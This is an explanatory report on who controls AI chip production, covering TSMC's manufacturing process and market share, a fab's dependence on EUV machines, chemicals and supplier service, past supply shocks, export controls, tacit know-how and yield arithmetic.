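# Who controls AI chip production: TSMC, distributed know-how and export controls

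## How an AI chip is made and where TSMC stands

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do the enormous number of multiplications and additions needed to train and run an AI model. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design these chips and have a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms, make them. For most accelerators outside China, that foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Its headquarters are in Hsinchu, in north-west Taiwan, and most of its plants are also in Taiwan.

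The United States relies on this concentration when it restricts which countries may buy AI chips. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that a state or company that controls a bottleneck such as advanced chips may hold power over others without having the stronger army. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan. Whether a stronger army could take control of the supply by seizing the factories depends on what happens inside them and on what must be delivered to them first.

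### From a design to a server

Nvidia's Blackwell, an accelerator that reached customers in late 2024, is one example of an AI chip. Nvidia's engineers, many of them in California, describe its circuits in code. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns the code into a layout of transistors and wires and simulates how the chip will behave. Most of this software comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from a division of Germany's Siemens.

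The engineers must work from a process design kit, a set of files from the foundry that specify what its plant can print and how the transistors will perform. They also buy ready-made circuit blocks to save work. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC lists 13 suppliers of design software and 37 suppliers of circuit blocks among its partners, and a library of around 93,000 blocks. Because a finished layout depends on the kit and these blocks, it fits one process at one foundry, and a firm that wants to move the chip to Samsung or Intel has to redo much of the physical design.

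TSMC next turns the layout into masks. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. An electron beam writes the pattern, and technicians carefully inspect and repair each plate because a flaw on a mask reappears in every chip printed from it.

The printing takes place in a fab, short for fabrication plant. The raw material is a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres (12 inches) across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern of a mask onto it, wash away part of the film, and then etch the uncovered areas, deposit new material on them or implant atoms in them. They repeat this cycle for each layer, which takes roughly three months for an advanced chip. The printing step, called lithography, uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV) for the coarser layers and extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which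 has a much shorter wavelength, for the finest. Only ASML in the Netherlands sells EUV machines. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, so the machine steps across the wafer and prints the same pattern repeatedly. Each copy, once sawn out, is called a die.

Before the wafer is cut into dies, test equipment touches fine probes to every die to find the ones that do not work. The share that work is called the yield, and a high yield is harder to achieve for AI chips than for most others because the dies are so large. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 square millimetres, close to the biggest that one exposure can print, or for more than 600 dies of 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor. If fifty fatal flaws fall at random on the wafer, they will ruin fewer than one in ten of the small dies or more than four in ten of the large ones. Blackwell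 uses two dies of about the largest printable size, joined so that they work as one processor.

A processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data if its memory sat elsewhere on the circuit board. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is placed right beside the processor and consists of stacked memory dies with connections running vertically through them. These stacks come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from the American company Micron, not from TSMC.

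Advanced packaging joins the processor dies to the memory, and AI companies cannot use the dies until this is done. TSMC's main method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The dies and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with far denser wiring than any circuit board can carry, and the interposer sits on a substrate that connects the unit to the rest of the system. In one version, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. In a newer one, CoWoS-L, small silicon bridges carry the densest connections and a cheaper material carries the others, which allows larger packages. TSMC measures package size in reticles, and one reticle is the area of a single exposure. It has made 3.5-reticle CoWoS-L packages since 2024, planned to qualify a 5.5-reticle version in 2026 and is developing a 9.5-reticle one. Demand for CoWoS has grown strongly since 2023.

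After packaging, the accelerators go through more tests, often at specialist firms in Taiwan such as King Yuan Electronics. Then companies such as Taiwan's Hon Hai, better known abroad as Foxconn, mount them on boards with ordinary processors, add networking, power supplies and cooling, and ship the finished servers. In October 2026 Hon Hai and Nvidia were using robots to assemble the GB300, a system built around a later version of Blackwell.

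Chip manufacturers group their processes into generations, called process nodes, and label them in nanometres (nm), such as 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm. The labels once referred to a real dimension on the chip. Shrinking the width of the lines by 30% roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area (0.7 times 0.7 is about a half), as *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) points out. Today the label is a brand name for a bundle of improvements in speed, power use and density, and no longer measures any particular part. TSMC counts its 4 nm processes as part of its 5 nm generation because they differ only slightly, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 accelerators both belong to that generation. A smaller number still means a newer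 and better process within one company, but it is only a loose guide for comparing processes between companies.

### Why one firm makes other firms' chips

In the 1970s and 1980s, as Goldberg and colleagues recount, most chip companies were integrated manufacturers, which designed, made, tested and sold their own chips. An engineer with a good idea for a chip but no fab had two poor options: raise the money to build one, or rent spare capacity from an established manufacturer. That manufacturer might sell a competing product, and it would take the capacity back when its own business picked up.

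The Taiwanese government set up TSMC in 1987 to make chips only to other companies' designs, and put it under Morris Chang, who had spent most of his career at Texas Instruments. TSMC still presents this as the basis of its customers' trust, because it has never designed or sold a chip under its own name and so does not compete with the companies that give it their designs. The arrangement allowed "fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factories, to multiply. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that they now make up roughly 90% of all semiconductor firms and earn about a third of the industry's revenue. Nvidia has been fabless since it was founded in 1993.

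The foundry model made it easy to enter chip design but left manufacturing to a few companies, partly because fabs are so expensive. Goldberg and colleagues put the fixed investment for a fab at about $2 billion, and a leading-edge plant now costs roughly ten times that. A design firm could rarely fill such a plant, but a foundry can by pooling orders. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Every wafer also gives engineers another chance to find out what is going wrong, so the manufacturer with the most wafers tends to reach good yields sooner, which attracts more customers. Design kits and circuit blocks then make it hard for customers to leave, since they would have to redesign their chips.

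TSMC also reinvested 6.5% of its 2025 revenue in research and development, or about $8 billion based on the $122.54 billion in sales reported by Focus Taiwan. By comparison, Samsung, the second-largest foundry, had total foundry sales of $12.63 billion that year.

The foundry model seems to explain why chipmaking moved out of the design firms, but not why only one foundry stayed in front. UMC in Taiwan and GlobalFoundries in the United States are also pure foundries. Both stopped short of 7 nm because the next node cost more than they expected to earn from it, and GlobalFoundries abandoned its development programme in 2018. The rising cost of each new node and TSMC's very good execution better explain its lead. Liao (2026), in *Chip competition is getting fierce*, emphasises execution, arguing that TSMC sells "trusted manufacturing certainty", while Intel and Samsung have the ambition and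 much of the technology but have yet to convince customers on yield. The piece is an opinion column by someone who works at a Taiwanese research institute, but its argument is consistent with Samsung's small market share, which is hard to explain by a lack of money or machines.

### TSMC's position in 2026

TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.72 billion, 41.2% more than a year earlier, and the company expected between $52.3 billion and $54.3 billion in the fourth (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Most of the growth is in the newest processes. The table breaks down TSMC's wafer revenue, its income from chipmaking itself, by process node. The 2025 figures are from TSMC's *台积电2025年第四季度及全年业绩报告*, the second-quarter 2026 figures from TSMC (2026), and the third-quarter figures from 박 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*.

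| Node | 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | none | 3% | 8% |
| 3 nm | 24% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 nm (including 4 nm) | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| 7 nm | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| All at 7 nm and below | 74% | 77% | 79% |

A new node is expensive at first. TSMC's gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4% between the two quarters, though it is still high for a manufacturer. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to the growing volume of 2 nm chips.

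TSMC's share of the world's chipmaking depends on how the market is defined. The widest definition is TSMC's own "Foundry 2.0", which includes packaging, testing, mask-making and integrated manufacturers such as Intel, but not memory makers. TSMC puts its share of that market at 40% in 2025, up from 34% the year before. The usual measure is foundry revenue alone. By that measure, TSMC had 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, China's largest foundry, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* gives 73% for the first quarter.

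These shares mix AI processors with chips for cars and washing machines, so they understate TSMC's share of the most advanced chips. Revenue figures give a rough minimum for that share. TrendForce's figure for TSMC, $40.2 billion, is the company's entire revenue, and heise online's *Chip manufacturing* calculates that about 85% of revenue comes from making chips, with most of the rest from packaging. Wafers therefore brought in about $34 billion, and 77% of that, or about $26 billion, came from 7 nm and below. Samsung's foundry business and SMIC together took in $6.3 billion. Even if all of that had come from equally advanced chips, which it certainly did not, TSMC would have had about 80% of the foundry revenue at those nodes, so its true share must be higher. The estimate relies on an 85% figure from the end of 2025 and leaves out the processors that Intel makes for itself. It also measures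 revenue, so TSMC's share of wafers could be lower if it charges more for each one.

TSMC's lead may not be permanent, because Intel and Samsung also make 2 nm chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, Intel with a laptop processor and Samsung with a phone processor, and expected the first device with a TSMC 2 nm chip only in the third quarter. But being first to sell a chip labelled 2 nm does not bring high volume. On the same rough arithmetic, TSMC's 2 nm chips earned around $3 billion in the third quarter, nearly as much as Samsung's foundry business had earned from all its nodes in the second.

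TSMC also depends on a small number of customers for most of its revenue. Its ten largest customers accounted for 76% in 2024, up from 68% two years earlier, and the largest alone for 22%, according to TSMC. Companies headquartered in North America provided 75% in 2025. The most important AI customers are Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which helps Google and others turn their own designs into working chips. Orders from these three firms are driving TSMC's current expansion at 3 nm, where analysts cited by TrendForce expected it to start 180,000 wafers a month early in the fourth quarter of 2026, up from 150,000 in the first half. AMD is also moving to 2 nm for its next accelerators. None of these firms can easily buy more than its allotment, because TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm generations were both fully booked in the second quarter. They share those lines with phone makers, whose chips brought in 29%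 of TSMC's revenue in 2025.

TSMC counts nine fabs in Taiwan and five abroad. Four of the nine are very large 12-inch sites, each with several production halls, and the other five use smaller wafers to make older types of chips. The foreign plants are in Nanjing, Shanghai, Kumamoto in Japan, Arizona and Washington state, and another is under construction in Dresden. Among the foreign plants, only Arizona was making chips at 7 nm or below at the end of 2025. It had been producing at 4 nm for about a year, and the building for its second plant, intended for 3 nm and more advanced chips, was up but not yet in production. Every 3 nm and 2 nm wafer TSMC had sold by then came from Taiwan, and the two advanced packaging plants it had announced for the United States were still only planned.

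## Tracing what a fab needs from outside

TSMC's fabs in Taiwan depend on machines from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, on weekly deliveries of chemicals and silicon, and on engineers from other companies. Some of these suppliers could stop a fab within days by withholding supplies. Others would need months or years, and many could only push up the price. A map of a fab's inputs helps to tell these suppliers apart.

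### Three numbers for each input

What a fab needs from outside depends on what it is supposed to produce. A fab that only has to keep making an existing chip needs much less than one that has to start making Nvidia's next accelerator. Producing finished accelerators, not just dies, also requires HBM and packaging materials, such as the insulating film in the substrates. The Japanese company Ajinomoto supplies nearly all of that film.

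For each input, the analyst then records the number of suppliers, the stock on hand and how long a substitute would take. The analyst should count only suppliers that the fab has already qualified, meaning that its engineers have tested the product in their own process and approved it. Even a regular supplier can cause large losses. In early 2019, TSMC received a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive film that coats the wafer, that contained an unwanted polymer, and it put the lost revenue at about $550 million. Fabs therefore test a new supplier's chemicals for months before using them for customers' orders.

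Stock is the time a fab could keep running on what it has in store or within easy reach. For a gas, this is the amount in the tanks divided by daily use. For a machine, it is less obvious, because the fab already owns the machine and loses it only when something breaks that its own staff cannot repair. Substitute time is the time needed to find another seller and to make, deliver, install and qualify the replacement.

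The same questions then apply to the suppliers' own suppliers. Two companies that sell competing machines but buy a vital part from the same workshop offer a fab much less protection than two independent suppliers would.

### How an EUV machine makes and focuses its light

EUV lithography is the obvious input to try this on, because ASML has no competitor there. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives the standard formula for how fine a pattern a machine can print, the Rayleigh criterion:

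smallest printable feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k1 accounts for the rest of the process. With k1 at 0.3, the best DUV machines (193 nm wavelength, aperture 1.35) can print features of about 43 nm in one exposure, and a standard EUV machine (13.5 nm, aperture 0.33) can print features of about 12 nm. A fab without EUV can still make finer patterns with DUV by splitting one layer over several exposures. But each extra exposure adds masks, steps and chances of a defect, so DUV is only a partial substitute for EUV, and a worse one at each new node.

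Light at 13.5 nm is hard to produce. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, then a much stronger pulse turns it into plasma, which emits EUV light. ASML puts the rate at 50,000 droplets a second. The second pulse strips up to 13 electrons from a tin atom, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, and scatters tin debris around the chamber. A flow of gas containing hydrogen captures most of this debris before it settles on the collector, the large curved mirror that gathers the light and reflects it onward.

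From there, mirrors guide the light through a vacuum because, as TRUMPF explains, almost everything absorbs it, including air and ordinary glass lenses. In the standard machine, four mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask, which is itself a mirror, and six more shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer. Each surface reflects at best about 70% of the light, so only about 2% is left after eleven reflections (0.7 to the eleventh power). A slightly worse mirror or a dirty collector therefore quickly reduces the fab's output.

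ASML designs and assembles the machine but buys about 80% of its materials from around 900 suppliers of parts and modules. The most important is Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, which makes all of ASML's lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors. ASML acknowledges in its report that it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss ended the relationship or could not produce for a long period. *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (Abdullahi, 2025) reports that Chinese engineers have built a prototype EUV machine but face the same obstacle, because only Zeiss can make mirrors precise enough.

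The laser comes from another German company, Trumpf. World of Photonics describes it as a pulsed 30-kilowatt system that fires 100,000 times a second, twice for each droplet. Cymer, an American company in San Diego that ASML bought in 2013, specialises in the light source around the laser. *EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM* (Fomenkov, 2016) describes Cymer's work on the droplet generator and on protecting the collector. The machine also needs vacuum pumps and equipment to treat its exhaust gas, and it stops if either fails. According to Semiconductor Digest, this equipment would ultimately have to be available 100% of the time to avoid limiting output.

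A fab's single supplier therefore amounts to at least three companies in two other countries, and nobody can quickly replace them. heise online's *Lithography systems* (2026) points out that they also limit how fast ASML can add machines. Building and testing a machine took 22 weeks until recently. ASML wants to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks but has already sold nearly all its output for 2027, The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports. Even a customer that is allowed to buy a machine and has $250 million to spend may have to wait until 2028.

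### What keeps the machine running

An EUV machine weighs 180 tons and has more than 100,000 components, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* (2019). Some wear out and need regular replacement. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) reports that the droplet generator lasted around 100 hours in 2014 and more than 1,000 hours, or six weeks, in 2019. The collector, a mirror, lost a tenth of its reflectivity after about 46 days of pulses in 2021, according to ASML figures cited in Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. Bits&Chips now reports that a collector lasts well over a year before a fab needs to replace it. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because a fab can keep using a collector that has lost a tenth of its reflectivity, but collectors clearly last longer than they did. Replacing a collector used to take the machine out of action for 48 hours,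 and a 2019 redesign cut this to between eight and ten, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*.

*Inside ASML*, a newsletter report by The Dutch Investors on a company tour, puts the uptime of EUV machines at 80% to 85%, compared with more than 95% for DUV machines. An EUV machine is therefore down for 25 to 34 hours a week. The laser causes little of this downtime. Trumpf's head of laser service says in Schilling's *The reliability of our products is crucial* that the laser is available more than 99% of the time, so it is down for less than two hours a week.

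People who do not work for the fab do much of the work in those hours. ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, some of them work at chip plants full time, as do staff of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and coating machines, doing preventive maintenance, calibrating the machines and swapping parts. The engineers on site are generalists. ASML's *Customer Support* explains that specialists in one section of the machine advise them remotely, and that a technical support team takes over when the first-line engineers cannot fix a fault. Trumpf trains ASML's staff to do over 95% of the service work on the laser themselves, answers their calls within 30 minutes when they get stuck, and sends its own specialists for the rest.

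ASML's *Customer support* reports that the company fills more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours, from warehouses close to its customers' machines. With deliveries this reliable, a fab has little reason to pay for a large stock of its own, so the parts it depends on may be in the supplier's warehouse. ASML also reuses 90% of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories, so a fab that loses contact with ASML loses its repair service as well as its supply of new parts.

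Some experts think that China's advanced chipmaking machines would all be inoperable within a year without their makers' engineers, according to ChinaTalk. The MATCH Act, an American bill that would ban the servicing of key machines in China, is based on this reasoning, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026). The experts' estimate is probably too pessimistic for simpler machines. Chamberlain (2016), in *WFE Servicization*, found that chipmakers expect to do most simple maintenance themselves and train their staff almost to the level of the supplier's certified engineers. They buy service contracts mainly for machines that are too complex, or whose parts are too expensive, to maintain alone. Fewer than 2% of the machines in South Korea were under contract, but Korean fabs were less independent than this figure suggests, because Asian customers also tend to expect service as part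 of the purchase.

In both accounts, the EUV machine is the hard case. ASML trains customers' engineers at centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan, and a large fab can take parts from one broken machine to repair another. Swapping parts works well when different parts fail, but it helps little with collectors, which wear out at the same rate in every machine, because moving half-used ones around doesn't add to their total remaining life. A reasonable guess is that EUV output would begin to fall within weeks or months of a complete break with ASML and would be very low after one to two years. No fab has been through this, so these estimates could easily be too short or too long.

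### The rest of the list

Etching and deposition machines come from a handful of companies, mainly Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These companies compete, but a fab cannot simply swap one brand for another, because its recipes (the temperatures, pressures, gas flows and timings for each step) suit a particular machine. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* notes that the maker normally provides calibration, consumable parts, software updates and repairs. A fab that expects trouble can stockpile parts or look for independent repairers. The Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff* reports that hundreds of American engineers left advanced Chinese fabs when US rules forced them to stop supporting those fabs in October 2022. They came from companies including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the leading maker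 of inspection machines.

Photoresist is the hardest material to replace. Four Japanese companies make most of the advanced kinds, and each formula suits a particular layer and process. It also spoils after some months, so a fab can usefully store only a limited amount, while wafers keep much better. Fabs use huge amounts of nitrogen, which usually comes from a plant on or near the site that separates it from air. But helium comes from a few natural gas fields, many of them in the United States and Qatar.

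Losing outside supplies of masks, design software and customers' designs would have little effect on whether a fab could run next month, but its products would become obsolete sooner. TSMC makes most of its own masks, and a finished set can print the same chip for years. If Nvidia and Synopsys broke off all contact tomorrow, TSMC could still produce today's Blackwell dies, but it could not get the next design or easily correct a flaw in the current one.

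A fab depends on outside supplies of power and water. Each EUV machine draws more than a megawatt, and TSMC uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. Batteries and generators protect the most sensitive equipment but cannot run a fab. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel. Liquefied natural gas supplies nearly half of its power, and its storage tanks hold less than two weeks' supply. Water is easier to manage because fabs recycle most of it. During the 2021 drought, TSMC brought in extra water by lorry and kept producing.

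The table lists these inputs for an advanced fab in Taiwan. Chipmakers do not publish their inventories, so the last two columns are rough estimates. They assume that current suppliers stop all deliveries and support, but that the fab can still buy from others.

| Input | Main suppliers | How long the fab could continue | Time for a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines, with parts and service | ASML only | Falling output from weeks or months on | Many years |
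| DUV machines, with parts and service | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Months to years | One to three years |
| Etching and deposition machines, with parts and service | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and some smaller firms | Months to years | One to three years |
| Inspection machines | KLA, with Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec | Months to years, with worse yields | One year to several |
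| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron | Weeks to months | Months |
| Photoresists | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Weeks to a few months | Several months to years |
| Gases and other chemicals | Several for most, few for the purest | Days to months | Weeks to about a year |
| Masks | TSMC itself; blank EUV plates from Hoya and AGC | Years for existing chips | A year or more for the blanks |
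| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Years for existing chips | Years |
| Customers' designs | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and others | Years for existing chips | Years |
| Power and water | Local utilities | Minutes to hours for power, days for water | None at this scale |

### When production stops and when it resumes

An input causes a stoppage only if its stock runs out before a substitute is ready. If several inputs fail together, production stops when the first irreplaceable stock runs out, and resumes only when the slowest substitute is ready. With S for the days of stock and R for the days until a substitute works, and counting only inputs for which R is larger than S:

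stop = the smallest S; restart = the largest R

Suppose a fab loses three inputs on the same day. It has 60 days of a gas and can get a new source in 45, so losing the gas doesn't stop production. It has 90 days of photoresist and needs 300 days to qualify another. A machine part will last 200 days, and a replacement will take 2,000. The fab stops on day 90, when the photoresist runs out, and can't restart until the part arrives on day 2,000. If a government solved the photoresist problem, the fab would gain 110 days of production but restart no sooner.

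The input that could stop a plant soonest is often easier to restore than the one that could keep it shut longest. In Taiwan, electricity could fail within hours, but a repaired line or a gas tanker would restore it. EUV parts would take much longer to run out, but only ASML and its suppliers could replace them. People may call either input critical, so it helps to ask whether they mean how soon its loss would stop the plant or how long the plant would stay shut.

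Real plants shut down more gradually than this. As stocks run down, managers save the scarce material for the most valuable chips, accept a somewhat lower yield or slow the line, all of which stretch S. High prices can shorten R by attracting new producers and leading buyers with less urgent needs to give up their share. An analyst who takes both numbers from normal times will therefore tend to predict stoppages that start too early and last too long.

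### Four shocks and what softened them

In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its controls on three materials that Korean chip and display makers needed: hydrogen fluoride, photoresists and fluorinated polyimides. Japanese exporters, who had been able to ship them under general licences, now had to apply for each contract and could wait up to 90 days for a decision. By common estimates at the time, Japan produced about 90% of the world's photoresists and fluorinated polyimides and about 70% of its hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning. Korean companies were thought to hold between one and three months' supply. If these estimates were right, Samsung and SK Hynix should have run into serious trouble by the autumn.

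They kept producing, partly because Japan did not stop the trade and approved the first shipment of photoresist in August. Samsung also turned to a plant in Belgium partly owned by the Japanese company JSR. For hydrogen fluoride, the Korean company Soulbrain expanded its production and had a very pure grade ready by early 2020. That year, Korea's imports of the chemical from Japan were more than 80% below their 2018 level. But Korea still bought most of its photoresist from Japan years later, as one would expect for a product whose exact formula matters so much. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

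Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test because this time the supply disappeared. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the neon chipmakers used, and both shut down within weeks. Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of DUV machines, which print most of a chip's layers even at the newest nodes. The price of neon rose severalfold, but no major chipmaker is known to have stopped production for lack of it.

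Neon prices had already soared in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Over the following years, chipmakers built up stocks and found other suppliers, and laser makers reduced the amount of neon their machines used. In 2022 Chinese producers sold more neon, and the steelmaker Posco began to supply it from its own air-separation plant in South Korea. Neon is a tiny part of the cost of a wafer, so fabs could pay much higher prices for it.

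China's 2025 export controls on rare earths gave ASML a similar problem with the magnets in its machines. ASML had started preparing in early 2024, and it reported no material effect on customers in its annual report. That is only weak evidence of resilience, because China suspended the restrictions after a trade agreement with the United States.

An electricity shortage did close a large fab, Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas. The local utility cut the plant's power when a winter storm hit the state in February 2021, and the plant had no stored electricity to draw on and no second supplier. The blackout ended within days, but Samsung needed more than a month to get back to normal and lost around 71,000 wafers.

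These cases are a reason to doubt any claim that losing a single chemical or gas could stop chipmaking. A supplier's market share indicates how many buyers would need a new source, but not how long they would take to find one. Other companies already purified hydrogen fluoride and neon or could learn to, and each shortage gave them a strong reason to expand. The case for calling EUV machines irreplaceable is much stronger, because there was no second producer to raise output, and a higher price would not enable another company to match Zeiss's optics within a year or two.

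The four shocks are also weak evidence of what happens when a fab loses many inputs at once. Samsung could buy photoresist in Belgium because the Belgian plant and its Japanese part-owner were willing to sell and the governments involved allowed it. Under a coordinated embargo, the second supplier of photoresist, the second supplier of etching machines and the company that repairs the pumps might all refuse at once. A map drawn for ordinary shortages would list them as substitutes, so an analyst studying an embargo has to remove every supplier whose government is likely to take part.

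## Measuring the know-how held by people and routines

A fab can have every machine, chemical and wafer it needs and still produce almost no working AI chips. Its engineers have to know how to run the process, and nobody has written down everything they know. Outsiders can measure this knowledge only indirectly, through effects such as the share of chips that work and how quickly costs fall as a company gains experience.

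### Why instructions are often not enough

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, called such knowledge tacit. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Most cyclists can't explain how they keep a bicycle upright, and a beginner who had read a perfect explanation would still fall off.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge among scientists by following physicists in several laboratories who were trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. According to *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. It was obvious whether a copy worked, because the beam could make the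 laboratory wall smoke.

Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that journals had published good descriptions of the laser, but nobody who relied on them alone could make one work. The people who succeeded had spent time in a laboratory that already had a working laser. One reason was that the circuit diagram showed a large capacitor connected to the top electrode, and physicists working from the diagram would naturally put this heavy part on the bench. The connecting wire was then too long, and its inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current, kept the laser from firing. Physicists who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built a frame too, whether or not they understood why it mattered.

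A single sentence in a paper could have solved the problem once someone had noticed it. Tacit knowledge therefore includes details that nobody has thought to mention as well as skills that nobody can put into words. Outsiders can find the missing details by trial and error, but this may take a long time. According to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), Western physicists needed twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge. They succeeded after a Glasgow group visited Moscow and a member of the Moscow team visited Glasgow.

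*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applies the idea to a much larger undertaking, the design of the atomic bomb. The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 expected the design to be fairly simple once they had the nuclear material. Their first plan provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to the version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

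In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers had Stalin's full support to copy it, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort, so missing skills explain only part of the delay.

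MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers used simulation programs of up to a million lines but insisted that these did not replace human judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if the designers stopped working and trained no successors, some of their skill would be lost and a later generation would have to reinvent it. They caution against exaggerating this loss, because anyone who starts again knows that the task is possible, can draw on skills from related industries, and may find a cruder design that is easier to build.

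The last of these is much less helpful in chipmaking. A state may settle for a crude bomb, but an AI company needs many thousands of affordable chips, so it gains little from a process that only occasionally works. Still, the Soviet Union got its bomb, and the Western physicists eventually repeated the sapphire measurements. In both cases a lack of tacit knowledge caused a delay, and an analyst has to estimate how long such a delay will last.

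### What the engineers of a fab know

Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps, and each has to be almost perfect. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one die in a thousand, only 37% of the dies would survive, compared with 90% if each step ruined one in ten thousand.

The steps also affect each other. When an etching step cuts slightly too deep, engineers can correct the etching or compensate in a later step, but either change may disrupt something that used to work. They cannot try every combination of settings, so they must judge which few are worth testing. They see the full effect of a change only when the wafer is finished months later, although measurements along the way give them some earlier evidence.

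Tracing a defect to its cause requires similar judgement. Software can plot the dead dies on a map of the wafer and list the machines the bad wafers had in common. A ring of dead dies may come from the polishing step or from the spinning that spreads photoresist over the wafer. A cluster near the edge may come from an etching chamber or a robot arm that touched the wafer. There are often many possible causes, and an engineer who remembers that a worn seal produced the same pattern two years ago can save the fab weeks of work.

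A large fab also has many machines of the same model, and no two behave exactly alike. An etching chamber that has just been cleaned, for example, may need to process some dummy wafers before its results settle. Engineers try to keep the machines matched so that a wafer turns out the same whichever one handles it. If they can't, they must either restrict each product to certain machines, which slows the fab, or accept more variation.

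No engineer knows the whole process. Some of the knowledge is in routines, such as who investigates an alarm, what the night shift tells the day shift and who may stop a production line. MacKenzie similarly describes the first atomic bombs as products of a complex organisation rather than of individuals. A company that hires a few excellent engineers from a competitor, as Chinese chipmakers have done in Taiwan, therefore gets only part of what those engineers could do in their old jobs. Other companies hold some of the know-how too. Goldberg and colleagues attribute TSMC's good yields partly to its close work with customers and equipment suppliers, who help it solve problems quickly.

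### What yield reveals

The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal flaws fall on the wafer at random and independently of each other. If a die has an area of A square centimetres and the defect density, D0, is the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre, then a die has A × D0 flaws on average. It works only if it has none, and the probability of that is:

Y = exp(-A × D0)

Nvidia's H100, the accelerator that preceded Blackwell, has a die of about 8.1 square centimetres. At a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, each die has 0.81 flaws on average, and the share of dies that work is exp(-0.81), or about 44%. The table compares the H100 with a phone processor of one square centimetre and assumes that a wafer holds 65 of the large dies.

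| Defect density (D0) | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of an 8.1 cm² die | Working large dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 43 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 1 |

Two fabs with identical machines could be in the second and third rows of this table. The one at 0.5 could still sell phone chips, though not very profitably. But it would get about one working AI die from each wafer, and each die would cost roughly 25 times as much as one from the fab at 0.1.

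An analyst can also turn the formula around to estimate the defect density from a reported yield:

D0 = -ln(Y) ÷ A

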